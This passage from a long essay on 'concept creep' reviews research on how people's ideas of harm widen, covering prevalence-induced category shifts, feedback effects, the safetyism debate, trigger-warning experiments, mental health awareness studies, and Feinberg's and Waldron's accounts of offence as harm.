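The teachers treat an incident as harmful if the average of its range position and its rank is 0.5 or more. For an incident of severity 5, the range position is 4/9, or 0.44. Forty incidents are milder and ten are equally severe, so the rank is 0.45. The average is about 0.45, so they do not treat the incident as harmful.

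The school then greatly reduces serious incidents. Of the next 100, there are 18 at each level from 1 to 5 and only two at each level from 6 to 10. The range position of a severity-5 incident is still 0.44, because the mildest and worst incidents are the same severity as before. But 72 incidents are now milder and 18 are equally severe, so its rank is 0.81 and its average is about 0.63. The teachers now count it as harmful. Severity 4 rises from 0.34 to 0.48, just short of counting as harmful.

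The teachers' records would also understate their success. The teachers counted 50 harmful incidents in the first period and would count 28 in the second, although only 10 of those 28 would have met their original standard. Levari and colleagues suggest that something like this may help explain why people working on a social problem can fail to notice that it is shrinking.

The theory also predicts that if one of the two incidents at level 10 had been far worse, say a 25, the teachers would once again let an incident of severity 5 pass, because its range position would fall to 4/24, or 0.17, and its average to 0.49. Albrecht and Spektor describe a similar experiment, published in 2022, in which Levari extended the range at the end that was becoming rare, and the effect shrank or disappeared. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a protector who keeps the worst past cases in mind should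 have a steadier threshold than one who compares each case only with last month's cases.

Under range-frequency theory, warnings fail because people make the comparison automatically. The theory less easily explains why the shift differs between women's and men's bodies, since it considers only the distribution of cases and so should predict the same shift for both. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that the size and timing of the colour shift fit both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory, in which people keep adjusting an internal cut-off in response to what they have recently seen and answered. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is also unclear whether people's categories change lastingly or revert when the mixture of cases does. A small neural network that they gave a version of the task did the opposite of what people do and favoured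 the more common category.

### The opposite effect, and when it appears

Older research seems to contradict this. People usually miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, such as knives in X-rays of suitcases. In a simulated baggage check in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of bags containing a weapon from 50% to 2%. Participants then missed a considerably larger share of the weapons, mainly because their idea of a target narrowed and they became less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon.

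Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback on participants' answers explained the difference. They showed blue and purple dots to people online and included 51 of them in the analysis. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after each dot on whether the answer was correct and once without. In both versions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 of the 600 dots. People widened "blue" when they got no feedback, as Levari's students had done, but narrowed it when they did. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted shapes as rounded or bumpy, gave similar results.

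Lyu and colleagues explain this by what a person can keep track of. Someone without feedback notices that she is pressing "blue" less often. She cannot tell whether blue dots have become rarer or she has become too strict, and if she suspects she is too strict, she will accept more doubtful dots. Someone with feedback can see her mistakes. When there are few blue dots, most of her mistakes are purple dots she called blue, so she becomes more cautious about calling anything blue.

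The order of the tasks mattered in the second experiment. People who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have remembered how rare the targets were.

The experimenters had to decide which answers were right before they could give feedback, so they divided the range of colours at the midpoint and called one side blue. They judged participants' answers by this definition rather than the participants' own, and it stayed fixed while the mixture of dots changed. Fixing a definition this way is easy for blue dots but much harder for emotional abuse.

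### Which institutions find out that they were wrong

Very few institutions receive messages like those. Lyu and colleagues observe that full and immediate feedback is impossible in much real work, because anyone who already had the right answers would not need to do the task.

Airport security and medicine come nearest to giving full feedback. A screener who opens a suspicious bag finds out whether it contains a knife, and a radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a shadow was a tumour. But nobody opens the bags the screener waved through, and a missed tumour may go undetected for years. Even with this partial feedback, radiologists and airport screeners tend to miss rare targets rather than see too many, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation. In a matching task, fingerprint examiners became more conservative with feedback, as the theory predicts, but without it their threshold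 did not change.

Courts get feedback slowly, through appeals. An appeal court can tell a judge that she set the threshold for significant harm too low, which may change her later decisions. But she gets this feedback only on cases that somebody appeals, and no one tells the appeal judges whether their own idea of harm has changed.

Ethics boards, schools and child protection services are worse placed to learn when they have intervened needlessly. A board that rejects a harmless experiment will never learn that it was harmless, because nobody will run it. If a social worker intervenes in a family and the child does well, she cannot easily tell whether she prevented harm or there was none to prevent. The strongest criticism tends to follow a missed case, when a child known to the authorities dies and an inquiry asks why they did so little. A family that received an unnecessary visit may complain,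 but this rarely has as much effect. These institutions resemble the participants without feedback, except that the little feedback they do get usually pushes them to widen their concept of harm.

Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into a professional's ordinary work, or giving people practice with feedback before they search for something rare. An institution that judges harm has no known answers, but it could have its staff judge the same set of old cases again every few years. If they classed more of those cases as harmful, that would be a warning that their concept of harm was widening.

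### The more people talk about a harm

Concepts might also widen because people use them more. Successful ideas attract researchers and practitioners, who apply them to new problems. In an article published in The New Indian Express in 2026, Haslam writes that books now mention "trauma" six times more often than half a century ago, and that this prominence is one reason the concept has broadened.

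To test the idea, researchers have to establish which came first. In *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023) returned to the psychology abstracts and scored the words near "trauma" for severity. More frequent use of "trauma" in earlier years helped to predict milder neighbouring words in a given year, even after allowing for severity in earlier years and the general trend. An earlier analysis by Haslam's group found a similar link between frequency and breadth, the horizontal side of concept creep.

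This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but it does not prove that frequency causes the change. The technique detects what economists call predictive causation, meaning that one series helps to forecast another. Baes and colleagues had only 35 yearly observations. A computer searched a very large number of possible time lags for the best fit, and the two resulting models contained nine and eleven predictive terms. With so many terms and so few observations, the models could easily have fitted a pattern that would not recur in other data. The decline in severity was also modest. Time accounted for about 7% of the yearly variation, or 12% when they counted only nouns.

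The direction of causation is also unclear. Haslam and McGrath note that a word that gains meanings tends to be used more, so broader meaning may raise frequency as well as the reverse. Something else may have raised both. One candidate is the PTSD diagnosis, which produced much research and gave psychologists reasons to study less extreme events. Haslam and McGrath point out, however, that "trauma" had been rising steadily in books since before 1980, with no sudden jump when the diagnosis arrived.

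The result for one word may not hold for others. In 2024 Baes and colleagues described the findings on falling severity for "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma" as mixed. "Anxiety" and "depression" came to appear alongside more severe words, which suggests that frequent use does not always make a harm word milder.

### Fewer severe cases

If people widen categories when clear cases become rare, long-term declines in violence and disease should have widened people's idea of harm. McGrath and Haslam cite evidence that life in Western societies is becoming safer while attention to abuse, bullying and trauma grows. Levari and colleagues suggest that this tendency to widen categories might also explain why most people think the world is getting worse despite great progress against poverty, illiteracy and infant mortality.

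The two trends fit, but their dates fit less well. Vylomova and Haslam found that most harm words shifted furthest between the 1980s and the 1990s. Recorded violent crime in the United States was still rising for much of that period and did not peak until the early 1990s. The explanation could still hold if concepts respond to the severe harm that a particular group encounters. A psychologist's idea of bullying, for example, may depend on the schools she visits and hardly at all on the national murder rate. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because researchers would need to count severe cases and measure the breadth of the concept in the same place over many years.

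If harm concepts widen as harm becomes rarer, they should narrow as it becomes more common. When Levari's team made blue dots more common, students applied "blue" to a narrower range of colors. Similarly, a town that suffers a wave of serious violence should become more tolerant of minor scuffles. If it became stricter instead, alarm would seem a much more important cause than rarity.

### Organisations that need cases

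Many people suspect a less innocent cause. An organisation that exists to fight a harm has a reason to keep finding it. Its staff want to keep their jobs, its donors want to see a need, and its founders believe in the work. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. In 1958, three years after Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use, it turned to birth defects. Most people would say it was right to do so, and it made the change openly. It is therefore an example of an organisation continuing after its original problem had receded, rather than quietly stretching a definition.

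The closest idea in the research on concept creep is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "opprobrium entrepreneurs", people who deliberately redraw a concept so that others will condemn behaviour they used to tolerate. Haslam and McGrath accept that such people cause some of the creep. The activists who stretched "critical race theory" would be an example. But Sunstein's term covers anyone with a cause, including people who gain nothing from it, and opponents can see and answer a campaigner who argues in public for a wider definition. Showing that funding itself widens harm concepts would require comparing organisations whose income depends on the number of cases with similar ones whose income does not.

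Incentives can also narrow what counts as harm. A child protection service with a fixed budget and too many referrals has good reason to raise its threshold, and so does an insurer that pays for treatment. Fabiano and Haslam found no general loosening of diagnoses in psychiatry, where incentives should favor it because drug companies can profit from looser diagnoses. If financial incentives did have an effect, they loosened only a minority of diagnoses, or they worked by adding new disorders.

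The students in Levari's experiments had no budget to defend and no cause to promote, yet they rejected more proposals when bad ones became rare. So when an ethics board does the same, the widening alone doesn't show that its members are protecting their own importance.

### Concern for victims

Haslam's preferred explanation is a growing sensitivity to harm. The main historical evidence for it comes from a study, described by Haslam and McGrath, in which Melissa Wheeler and others tracked the vocabulary of five kinds of moral concern in millions of books from 1900 to 2007. Words about harm and care, such as "compassion", "safety", "damage" and "suffer", gradually became less common over most of the twentieth century, with small spikes during the two world wars. From about 1980 their use rose steeply. None of the other four kinds of moral language followed the same course, and the rise coincided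 with the period when harm concepts broadened most.

The timing is suggestive, but the explanation may be circular. If people come to regard neglect, shunning and online insults as harms, they will use harm words more often when writing about them. The rise in harm words could then be a result of the wider concepts rather than their cause. Wheeler's data cannot separate the two, because books show what people wrote about, not how easily suffering moved them. The wartime spikes show that writers also use harm words more when there is more harm to write about.

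Comparisons between individuals offer some independent support. McGrath and colleagues found that people who base their morality on avoiding harm tend to hold broader harm concepts. In a conference abstract, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues report that most traits that predict broad concepts are prosocial. Sympathy is one of these traits, though it was only a weak predictor among the Australian students. People who feel vulnerable also tend to have somewhat broader concepts, so self-protection may be part of the motive.

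None of these comparisons shows that people have become more compassionate since 1980. Even if they had, concern for victims would not explain every broad concept that conservatives hold. It may well explain a broad concept of terrorism, but it is hard to explain a broad concept of personal responsibility that way.

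## Distress as harm and the dispute over safetyism

Feinberg resisted counting distress itself as a harm, and so do McLeod and colleagues, though anyone with strong sympathy for victims will find it natural to do so. Some schools and universities do count distress as a harm, and their critics argue that the resulting protection makes young people more fragile. That argument is hard to assess while "distress" can mean anything from an unhappy afternoon to a psychiatric illness.

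### Distress, injury and disorder

Passing distress, such as a girl's misery when her team loses, fades soon after its cause does. A lasting psychological injury continues after its cause has ended and changes how a person functions. Months after being mocked, for example, a boy may still be unable to sleep or may still avoid a certain corridor. A diagnosable disorder meets published criteria, such as those in the DSM. Injury and disorder overlap, but the boy may not meet the criteria for any disorder, and a person can become depressed without anyone having injured him.

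Doctors have long treated disorders as harm, and their criteria exclude most ordinary distress. *Prevalence of Resilience After Trauma* explains that, under the 2000 edition of the DSM, a patient had PTSD only if she relived the event, either avoided reminders of it or felt numb, and was constantly on edge, each for more than a month. The duration matters because most people cope. *Investigating Intellectual Safetyism* (Pratt, 2023), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, cites research on people in the New York area six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 65% had at most one symptom of PTSD, and about 1% of Manhattan residents met the threshold for the disorder.

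English judges have made a similar distinction between distress and psychiatric illness. In *Hinz v Berry* (1970), a woman saw a car hit her family at the roadside, killing her husband. The Court of Appeal allowed her damages for the depression that followed but not for her grief, because such a claim required a recognisable psychiatric illness. In *R v Chan-Fook* (1994), the same court held that "actual bodily harm" could include psychiatric injury but not emotions such as fear, distress or panic.

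Parliament has made exceptions, often where someone keeps causing the distress. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers conduct that causes distress, but only if it is repeated. Since 2015, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative has also been a crime. Child protection law covers lasting injury short of a disorder, since a court can act on impaired development without a diagnosis. A single upsetting event with no lasting effect has usually counted for little in either law or medicine.

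### The argument against safetyism

In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer who leads the American free-speech group FIRE, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt criticise what they call "safetyism", a culture that treats safety, including emotional safety, as a value that overrides others. Pratt cites Brown University, where in 2015 students upset by a controversial speaker could go to a room with colouring books, calming music and a video of puppies.

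Lukianoff described on FIRE's website how students and administrators at Truman State University in Missouri refused to recognise a club for animal rights and veganism because its members might suffer "emotional" harm when they met hostile opposition. The refusal disadvantaged the students it was supposed to protect. The university recognised the club after FIRE intervened.

Lukianoff and Haidt's argument amounts to a loop:

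1. An institution classes distress as harm.
2. It therefore removes the sources of distress.
3. People get less practice at coping.
4. They become more easily distressed.
5. They demand more protection, and the institution counts still more things as harm.

The claim about practice relies on an idea from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls a system "antifragile" if, like muscle, it grows stronger under stress and weaker without it. Lukianoff and Haidt think adolescents are antifragile too, and that a classroom is a good place to meet manageable difficulties. They add that universities encourage cognitive distortions, such as assuming the worst, for example by describing a visiting speaker as a danger. Therapists teach anxious patients to challenge these habits of thought.

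Each step could fail even if the others held. A university might class distress as harm but respond by hiring counsellors rather than changing the reading list. A student who misses one upsetting lecture may lose little, because exams, break-ups and conflicts with flatmates also give practice in coping with distress. The comparison with muscles does not establish how much stress is beneficial, since lifting too much weight injures them. Someone could therefore accept all of Taleb's claims about stress and still believe that a particular student is under too much of it.

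### Can words injure?

In a well-known *New York Times* article in July 2017, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that some kinds of speech can be a form of violence, because hostile words can cause stress and prolonged stress can damage the body, for instance by promoting inflammation. She thought that a short bout of stress from hearing an offensive opinion does no lasting damage and can be good for students. She therefore argued that a university should be willing to host a debate with someone whose views students hate, but could reasonably keep out a speaker whose purpose was to abuse and bully.

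Haidt and Lukianoff replied within days in *The Atlantic* and returned to the dispute in their book. They accepted that words can cause harm by causing stress, but argued that this does not make words violence. Ending a relationship or assigning a lot of homework can also cause stress, and nobody calls those violent. They also thought that believing words are violence was itself harmful, because students who expect a speech to injure them will find it more stressful, and some may feel entitled to respond with force.

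Their reply succeeds as an objection to the word "violence", but they concede that speech can do physical harm. The remaining dispute is over which speech causes lasting stress. The evidence is strongest for sustained verbal abuse of children. McCrory (2025), in *Verbal abuse changes how children’s brains develop*, writes that adults who routinely use words to humiliate or control children can alter the children's developing brains. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The words can harm scale*, cite studies that link persistent verbal abuse to differences in the brain and to inflammation. These are correlations, and children whose parents berate them daily often have other troubles at home, so the verbal abuse may not be the only cause.

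None of this applies to a lecture that a student can skip. Repeated insults are a harder case. Suppose a student hears a racial slur every few weeks for years, each time from a different stranger. No single remark causes prolonged stress, and no single speaker has abused her, but the remarks together might cause the harm Barrett describes. Comparing each insult with a heavy week of homework doesn't resolve the question, because homework ends and carries no threat.

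### Who believes it

To measure how strongly people believe that words do lasting harm, Pratt and colleagues asked 956 American adults to rate ten statements, such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read", on a sliding scale up to 100. The average was about 60. The belief correlated at 0.52 with support for censorship by authorities, so it could account for about 27% of the differences in that support. This is reasonable evidence that people who class distress as harm tend to want its sources removed, though the study measured what people would like an institution to do, not what any institution did.

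People who believed more strongly that words can cause lasting harm also reported more anxiety and depression, and less ability to recover from setbacks. Haidt and Lukianoff would expect that, but the belief need not be the cause, since someone who is already anxious has good reason to think that words can hurt her. Experience may matter too. Black participants scored about 11 points higher than white participants, and in The College Fix's *Belief that words cause lasting harm is tied to politics*, Pratt suggested that groups who face more hostile speech may learn the belief firsthand.

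The main evidence on distorted thinking is *Correlates of “Coddling”* (Celniker, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 786 American college students. Those who reported more cognitive distortions agreed more with safetyist beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for resilience, analytic thinking and other differences. They were also more likely to believe that words can harm. The result agrees with the book, but the survey questioned each student only once, so the same uncertainty remains about whether universities teach students to think this way or students who already think this way want more protection.

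### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning is a notice that the material ahead may upset readers or viewers, often by reminding them of a trauma. Supporters say it lets people prepare themselves or look away, while critics say it encourages avoidance and creates dread. Researchers can test both claims by randomly giving some people the warning before showing everyone the same material.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled these experiments; a draft from the previous year drew on 12 reports. People who had seen a warning felt about as bad after the material as people who had not. Warnings had no meaningful effect on whether people avoided the material, but they raised distress before it appeared. Bridgland and her colleagues advised against using warnings as a mental-health tool.

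These experiments give supporters no basis for claiming that content warnings reduce distress. They also give little support to the safetyism argument that warnings weaken people by depriving them of practice in facing upsetting material, because most participants who received a warning continued to the material anyway. A warning is a mild form of protection, since the upsetting passage stays on the syllabus.

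In an early experiment, Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018) tested Americans with no history of trauma, recruited online. Those who received trigger warnings rated themselves and other people as more emotionally vulnerable than those who did not. FIRE publicised the result, and its researchers then helped to repeat the experiment with college students in a preregistered study. *Trigger Warnings and Resilience in College Students* (Bellet, Jones and colleagues, 2020) did not replicate the effect on vulnerability and found only a small rise in anxiety. FIRE had good reason to want the original finding to hold, so its involvement makes the failed replication more persuasive.

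Jones, Bellet and McNally (2020), in *Helping or Harming?*, found no evidence that trigger warnings helped trauma survivors, the people for whom campaigners first proposed them. They gave 451 survivors passages from world literature, with or without warnings. The warnings led survivors to see their trauma as more central to who they were, which is closer to what the critics fear. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* summarises six other experiments in which warnings were neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful.

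Supporters also value trigger warnings because they let people choose what to see, as the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) notes, and this defence holds despite all of the above. A student whose brother killed himself may want to know that a film includes a suicide so that she can watch it at home rather than in a seminar. She could feel just as bad afterwards and still be glad of the choice. A university can give her that choice without claiming that the film would harm her.

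Experiments with one warning and one passage provide little evidence about the effects of years in a protective institution. Pratt's thesis came closer by following 107 first-year students for four weeks. Each week, he asked how often they had encountered trigger warnings, safe spaces and similar practices. At the start and end, he measured how resilient they thought they were and how anxious an online public speaking task made them. Exposure made no difference to either, though students with more exposure found the task more demanding.

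He concluded that the practices neither helped nor harmed, which is a little stronger than his data support. A sample of 107 has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27 or more but would usually miss one of 0.1. He also did not assign students to different levels of exposure, so anxious students might have sought the practices out. The study covered only a month at university, which makes it a poor test of a theory about growing up.

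### Does a wider idea of trauma make people less resilient?

If safetyism weakens people partly by changing what they count as harm, then teaching people a wider definition should make them cope worse. Jones and McNally (2020) tested this with 293 people in *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* Some participants received material that reserved "trauma" for exceptionally severe events, and others received material that applied it to any event that might cause emotional distress. Everyone then watched a short film clip involving a mutilated corpse. At least two days later, they reported any nightmares, unwanted memories and similar symptoms.

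People who had learned the broad definition of trauma were more likely to call the clip a trauma, but they did not report more symptoms. Across the whole sample, however, people with broader ideas of trauma had stronger negative emotions, and those who saw the clip as a personal trauma reported more symptoms in the following days.

The researchers controlled only the material participants read, so these findings do not establish that a wider concept of trauma led people to see the clip as a trauma and that seeing it that way caused their nightmares. Anxious people may be quicker both to call something a trauma and to have nightmares about it, whatever definition they have just read. Jones and McNally raised this possibility themselves and claimed only limited support for a causal effect. If anxiety explains the link, a narrower definition would have changed what anxious viewers called the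 film without reducing their nightmares.

*Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma* (Jones, Levari and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 276 and then 267 American adults classified descriptions of events one after another. People who read about traumatic events ended up with a narrower concept of trauma, much as students' concept of "blue" narrowed when blue dots became common. This suggests a version of the safetyism argument that does not depend on lost practice. If a university removed harrowing books from its courses, its students might have milder events for comparison and might then call more things traumatic. The experiments did not test this, and it would be worth testing in a real course.

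### Awareness and reported disorder

Governments and charities have spent two decades encouraging people to notice mental health problems, and over the same period more people have reported having them. In *The prevalence inflation hypothesis* (2022), the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that the campaigns are partly responsible for the rise, because they lead some people to recognise a real problem they had overlooked, as intended, and others to mistake milder distress for a disorder. That mistake may make them feel worse. For example, a person who decides that her nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding parties, and so become more anxious about them.

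*Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether awareness changes how people classify themselves. The participants were 215 young adults in Toronto who had no psychiatric diagnosis and had not scored high on a screening test for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In groups, they attended a half-hour workshop on sleep, a half-hour workshop on ADHD, or the ADHD workshop along with a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom makes a person more likely to notice or develop it. The table shows the share in each condition who rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" at 3 or more out of 5.

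| Workshop | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The ADHD workshop led many more participants to think their forgetfulness and restlessness might be a disorder, though the symptoms they reported did not change.

Sandra and colleagues call this false self-diagnosis, which somewhat overstates the finding. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so some of these people had probably moved only from "no" to "perhaps". The screening test also treats a score of 14 as a sign of risk, and the researchers accepted anyone scoring below 18, so a few participants may have had ADHD without knowing it. Encouragingly, the nocebo lesson halved the increase at first, and a week later the people who received it did not differ reliably from those who had learned about sleep.

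Other experiments have found similar results. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 654 people saw an invented social media post by someone with anxiety. Those whose version presented anxiety as normal and common were more likely to say they might have an anxiety disorder, but they were no more anxious. Symptoms changed only when the information was personal. In one study, participants scored their own emotional distress. A week later, researchers secretly raised some of the scores and asked participants to explain them. Participants accepted the false scores as their own, and after another week they reported more of the problems whose scores had been raised.

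### What happened in schools

Schools offer a larger test, because many now teach whole classes about mental health. Foulkes and colleagues report that these programmes reduce problems slightly on average, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the benefit tends to disappear within a year. Most of the evaluations are low quality. Among trials of lessons based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, 9% found at least one negative effect, compared with 33% of the high-quality trials.

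The most relevant trial, involving 153 schools and 12,166 pupils, tested a programme focused on awareness itself. Foulkes and colleagues report that it worsened internalising symptoms (inward problems such as anxiety and low mood) 9 to 12 months later. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study with a fictional post. In interviews about two other awareness programmes, around half of the pupils said the lessons had made them feel bad, for instance because thinking about their own possible symptoms worried them.

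Researchers in these trials measured symptoms by asking the pupils, and a pupil who has learned to notice low moods may report more of them without having more. To tell whether pupils' moods had worsened, researchers would need evidence that does not depend on the pupils' own accounts, such as attendance or a clinician's assessment. A trial that measures many outcomes will also sometimes find a negative effect by chance, so the 33% probably includes some false positives.

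School lessons do not fit the safetyism argument neatly, because teachers gave pupils more chances to practise coping, not fewer. Lukianoff and Haidt themselves recommend teaching children the basics of CBT, and some of the programmes that did harm were based on it. The results fit better with Foulkes and Andrews's suspicion that constant attention to feelings can make them worse. That suspicion applies equally to resilience classes favoured by critics of safetyism and to workshops run by therapists.

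Some evidence suggests that awareness increases demand for help. In Ontario, 10- to 24-year-olds made more outpatient mental health visits in the two months after the national campaign Bell Let's Talk spread on Twitter in February 2012. Lisa Lloyd, a clinical psychologist in the National Health Service, writes in the National Elf Service's *Mental health awareness* that children and families may now arrive describing ordinary difficulties in diagnostic language, and that turning them away can make them feel rejected and less willing to return when they are seriously ill. Neither account shows how many of the extra patients needed treatment, which determines whether the growth in demand is a success or a problem.

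### Has a generation changed?

Lukianoff has written on FIRE's site that he and Haidt expected a modest rise in anxiety and depression among the young, due at least partly to the promotion of cognitive distortions, but that it became "a huge spike". Yet the evidence that young people have different ideas of harm from their elders is thin. McGrath and Haslam found no reliable link between age and concept breadth. In the larger survey by Pratt and colleagues, younger people believed more strongly that words can harm, but the correlation with age was only −0.10, so age could account for about 1% of the differences in this belief. Both surveys measured people at a single point in time, so neither can show a change between generations.

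The decline in mental health also extends far beyond the places Lukianoff and Haidt describe. Cost of Living's *Mental health culture has not gone far enough* cites British data on more than 29 million people, which show that new cases of common mental disorders rose from 55.9 to 76.9 per 1,000 people per year between 2000 and 2019. American universities can hardly have caused this rise. Critics of the safetyism argument instead blame social conditions and long-standing failures of mental health policy, and some complain that awareness campaigns already distract from both by presenting distress as an individual medical problem.

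Haidt has changed his emphasis. *The Anxious Generation* (2024) puts much of the blame for young people's distress on the loss of unsupervised play in childhood and on smartphones and social media, though other psychologists dispute the claim about phones and social media. His argument about play still rests on the idea that people need practice at coping, but it places the damage years before college. If that is right, trigger warnings and safe spaces are mostly a consequence of the damage, and removing them would do little good.

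### When taking distress seriously helped

The awareness campaigns that worry Foulkes have also achieved their aims. Time to Change ran in England from 2007 to 2021 to improve attitudes towards mental illness, and Foulkes and colleagues report that attitudes improved more in regions where more people knew of the campaign. Attitudes were at their best in 2019 and had worsened by 2023, possibly in part because the campaign ended. In Australia, people became more positive about seeking help in states that funded Beyond Blue, a depression campaign, than in states that did not. Changes like these greatly help people who have hidden their depression for years out of shame.

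An older example comes from British hospitals, many of which in the early 1950s let parents visit a sick child only rarely, partly because children cried when their parents left. Staff thought that a child who had stopped crying had settled in. James Robertson, a social worker and colleague of the psychiatrist John Bowlby, filmed a two-year-old girl during an eight-day stay and argued that such children had withdrawn rather than recovered. In 1959 a government committee recommended that parents should be free to visit at any time, and hospitals accepted this over the following years. They had classed a child's distress as harm and removed its source, which is what the safetyism argument warns against, but few people now think that the children needed practice at coping with separation.

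## Offence and unhealthy habits as harm

A stranger's tasteless T-shirt rarely damages anyone, and a man who smokes alone in his garden damages mainly himself, so Mill's harm principle gives the state no reason to interfere with either. People who want the state to interfere seldom reject the principle. Instead, they argue that the conduct leads to something everyone already counts as harm, such as a mental illness, a bystander's lung disease or a larger tax bill. This kind of argument has become so common that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has claimed that the principle no longer limits the law. Some of the causal links are much stronger than others, and some of the same reasoning would also apply to mountaineering or a quarrel at dinner.

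### Feinberg's bus ride

In *Offense to others*, Feinberg (1985) asked readers to imagine riding a crowded bus to an important appointment. In 31 short scenes, the other passengers do unpleasant things that injure nobody. One man scrapes his fingernails across a slate. A group of mourners break open a coffin and hit the corpse in the face with hammers. A youth wears a T-shirt with a cartoon of the crucifixion and the caption "Hang in there, baby!" The traveller can escape only by getting off and arriving late.

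Most readers want the law to stop at least one of these scenes, yet it is hard to name an interest that the scene sets back. Feinberg concluded that liberals need an "offence principle" alongside the harm principle. On this principle, preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason to prohibit something, though not always a sufficient one.

Feinberg held that disgust, shame, embarrassment and similar states are not necessarily harmful in themselves. *A Critique of the Independence of the ‘Offense Principle’* (2020) explains that the harm principle therefore cannot justify punishing people for causing them, so he needed a second principle to cover offence. Feinberg's list of offended states, quoted in study questions from MIT OpenCourseWare, also includes irritation and boredom. Treating boredom as a harm would put tedious conversation in the same category as violence. Keeping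 offence separate from harm also allows the law to treat it more leniently, and Feinberg preferred injunctions, licensing rules and small penalties to long prison sentences.

Joel Feinberg asked legislators to estimate, before prohibiting offensive conduct, how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how many strangers would share it, giving little weight to unusual sensitivities. The offence counts for less if people can easily avoid it, and for nothing if they consented to it, for instance by buying a ticket to a horror film. Legislators should also consider how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether it expresses an opinion, and whether that person could do it elsewhere or is acting out of spite.

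A ban on scraping the slate is easy to justify, since nearly everyone hates the noise, nobody on the bus can escape it, and the man could do it at home. Banning the T-shirt is much harder to justify. The shirt may deeply hurt some Christians, but they can look away, and it expresses a view about religion.

Feinberg did not require the offence to be reasonable, partly because he did not want officials to decide which emotions are reasonable. In Alabama in 1955, an interracial couple holding hands on a bus would have offended many white passengers intensely. Feinberg's test would protect the couple because their affection matters so much to them, but it would still give the passengers' disgust some weight. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense* concludes that the state should punish merely offensive conduct only in a small range of clear cases, because mistakes are likely and place a heavy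 burden on the people whose liberty it restricts.

Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can encourage people to take offence more readily, so a law meant to reduce offence may increase it. This resembles the safetyism argument about distress and needs the same kind of evidence. Researchers would have to show that people became easier to offend after such a law, not just more willing to complain.

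The bus example matters because the traveller cannot escape the offensive conduct. Some people are also outraged merely by knowing what others do in private. Feinberg thought that anyone who wants to punish harmless, unwitnessed conduct must rely on either the offence principle or legal moralism, the view that the law may punish immorality as such. The offence principle gives little support for punishment here, because the outraged person can avoid most of the offence by thinking about something else. Feinberg also noted that police could enforce laws against private homosexuality only occasionally and at random, which created opportunities for blackmail and diverted effort from serious crime.

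### Turning offence into harm

Offensive conduct can also cause ordinary harm. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a Rutgers University dissertation, treats such conduct as only sometimes harmful, and ties harm to a reduction in a person's resources or capacity to function. A man who cannot sleep for weeks after a stranger abuses him has lost some of that capacity.

The British *Online Safety Act 2023*, which regulates social media and search companies, defines harm as physical or psychological harm in its section headed *“Harm” etc*. This includes harm that builds up when someone repeatedly encounters the same kind of content, even from different senders, and harm that people suffer because of what others do after seeing it. The provision on repetition would fit the student who hears a slur every few weeks from a different stranger, if the slurs came online. Each sender contributes only a little,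 but the platform, unlike anyone on a street, may be able to see the messages accumulate, and the Act makes it responsible.

If harm means psychological injury, a single tasteless T-shirt clearly does not count, since it injures almost nobody. Milder reactions are less clear, because "psychological harm" with no minimum severity could include an afternoon's misery. The limit then depends mostly on how words such as "significant" are interpreted.

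In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech damages its targets' standing as equal members of society, whether or not it upsets them. He agrees that the law should not protect people from offence, but treats this loss of standing as a separate harm. If shops along a street put up signs saying that Muslims are not welcome, a Muslim woman may be too tough to be upset, but she has still lost the assurance that she can shop, work and send her children to school there on the same terms as everyone else. Waldron compares the effect to pollution, in which many small contributions spoil something that people share.

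Waldron's argument deals better with the tough victim than a test based on feelings does, but its causal claim is hard to check. The signs may destroy the woman's assurance, or they may reveal that her neighbours were already hostile. In the second case, banning the signs could leave her no safer and less well informed. Waldron limits his argument to publicly visible vilification of people. He would allow attacks on Islam as a set of beliefs, although these may offend the woman more than the signs do.

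Patrick Devlin, an English judge, argued for a much broader ground for legal intervention, which requires no injured individual or group. In 1957 the Wolfenden committee recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality helps hold society together, so society may use the law against immorality just as it does against treason. He proposed to identify this morality by asking what ordinary jurors would think, and he wanted the law to tolerate whatever did not provoke real disgust.

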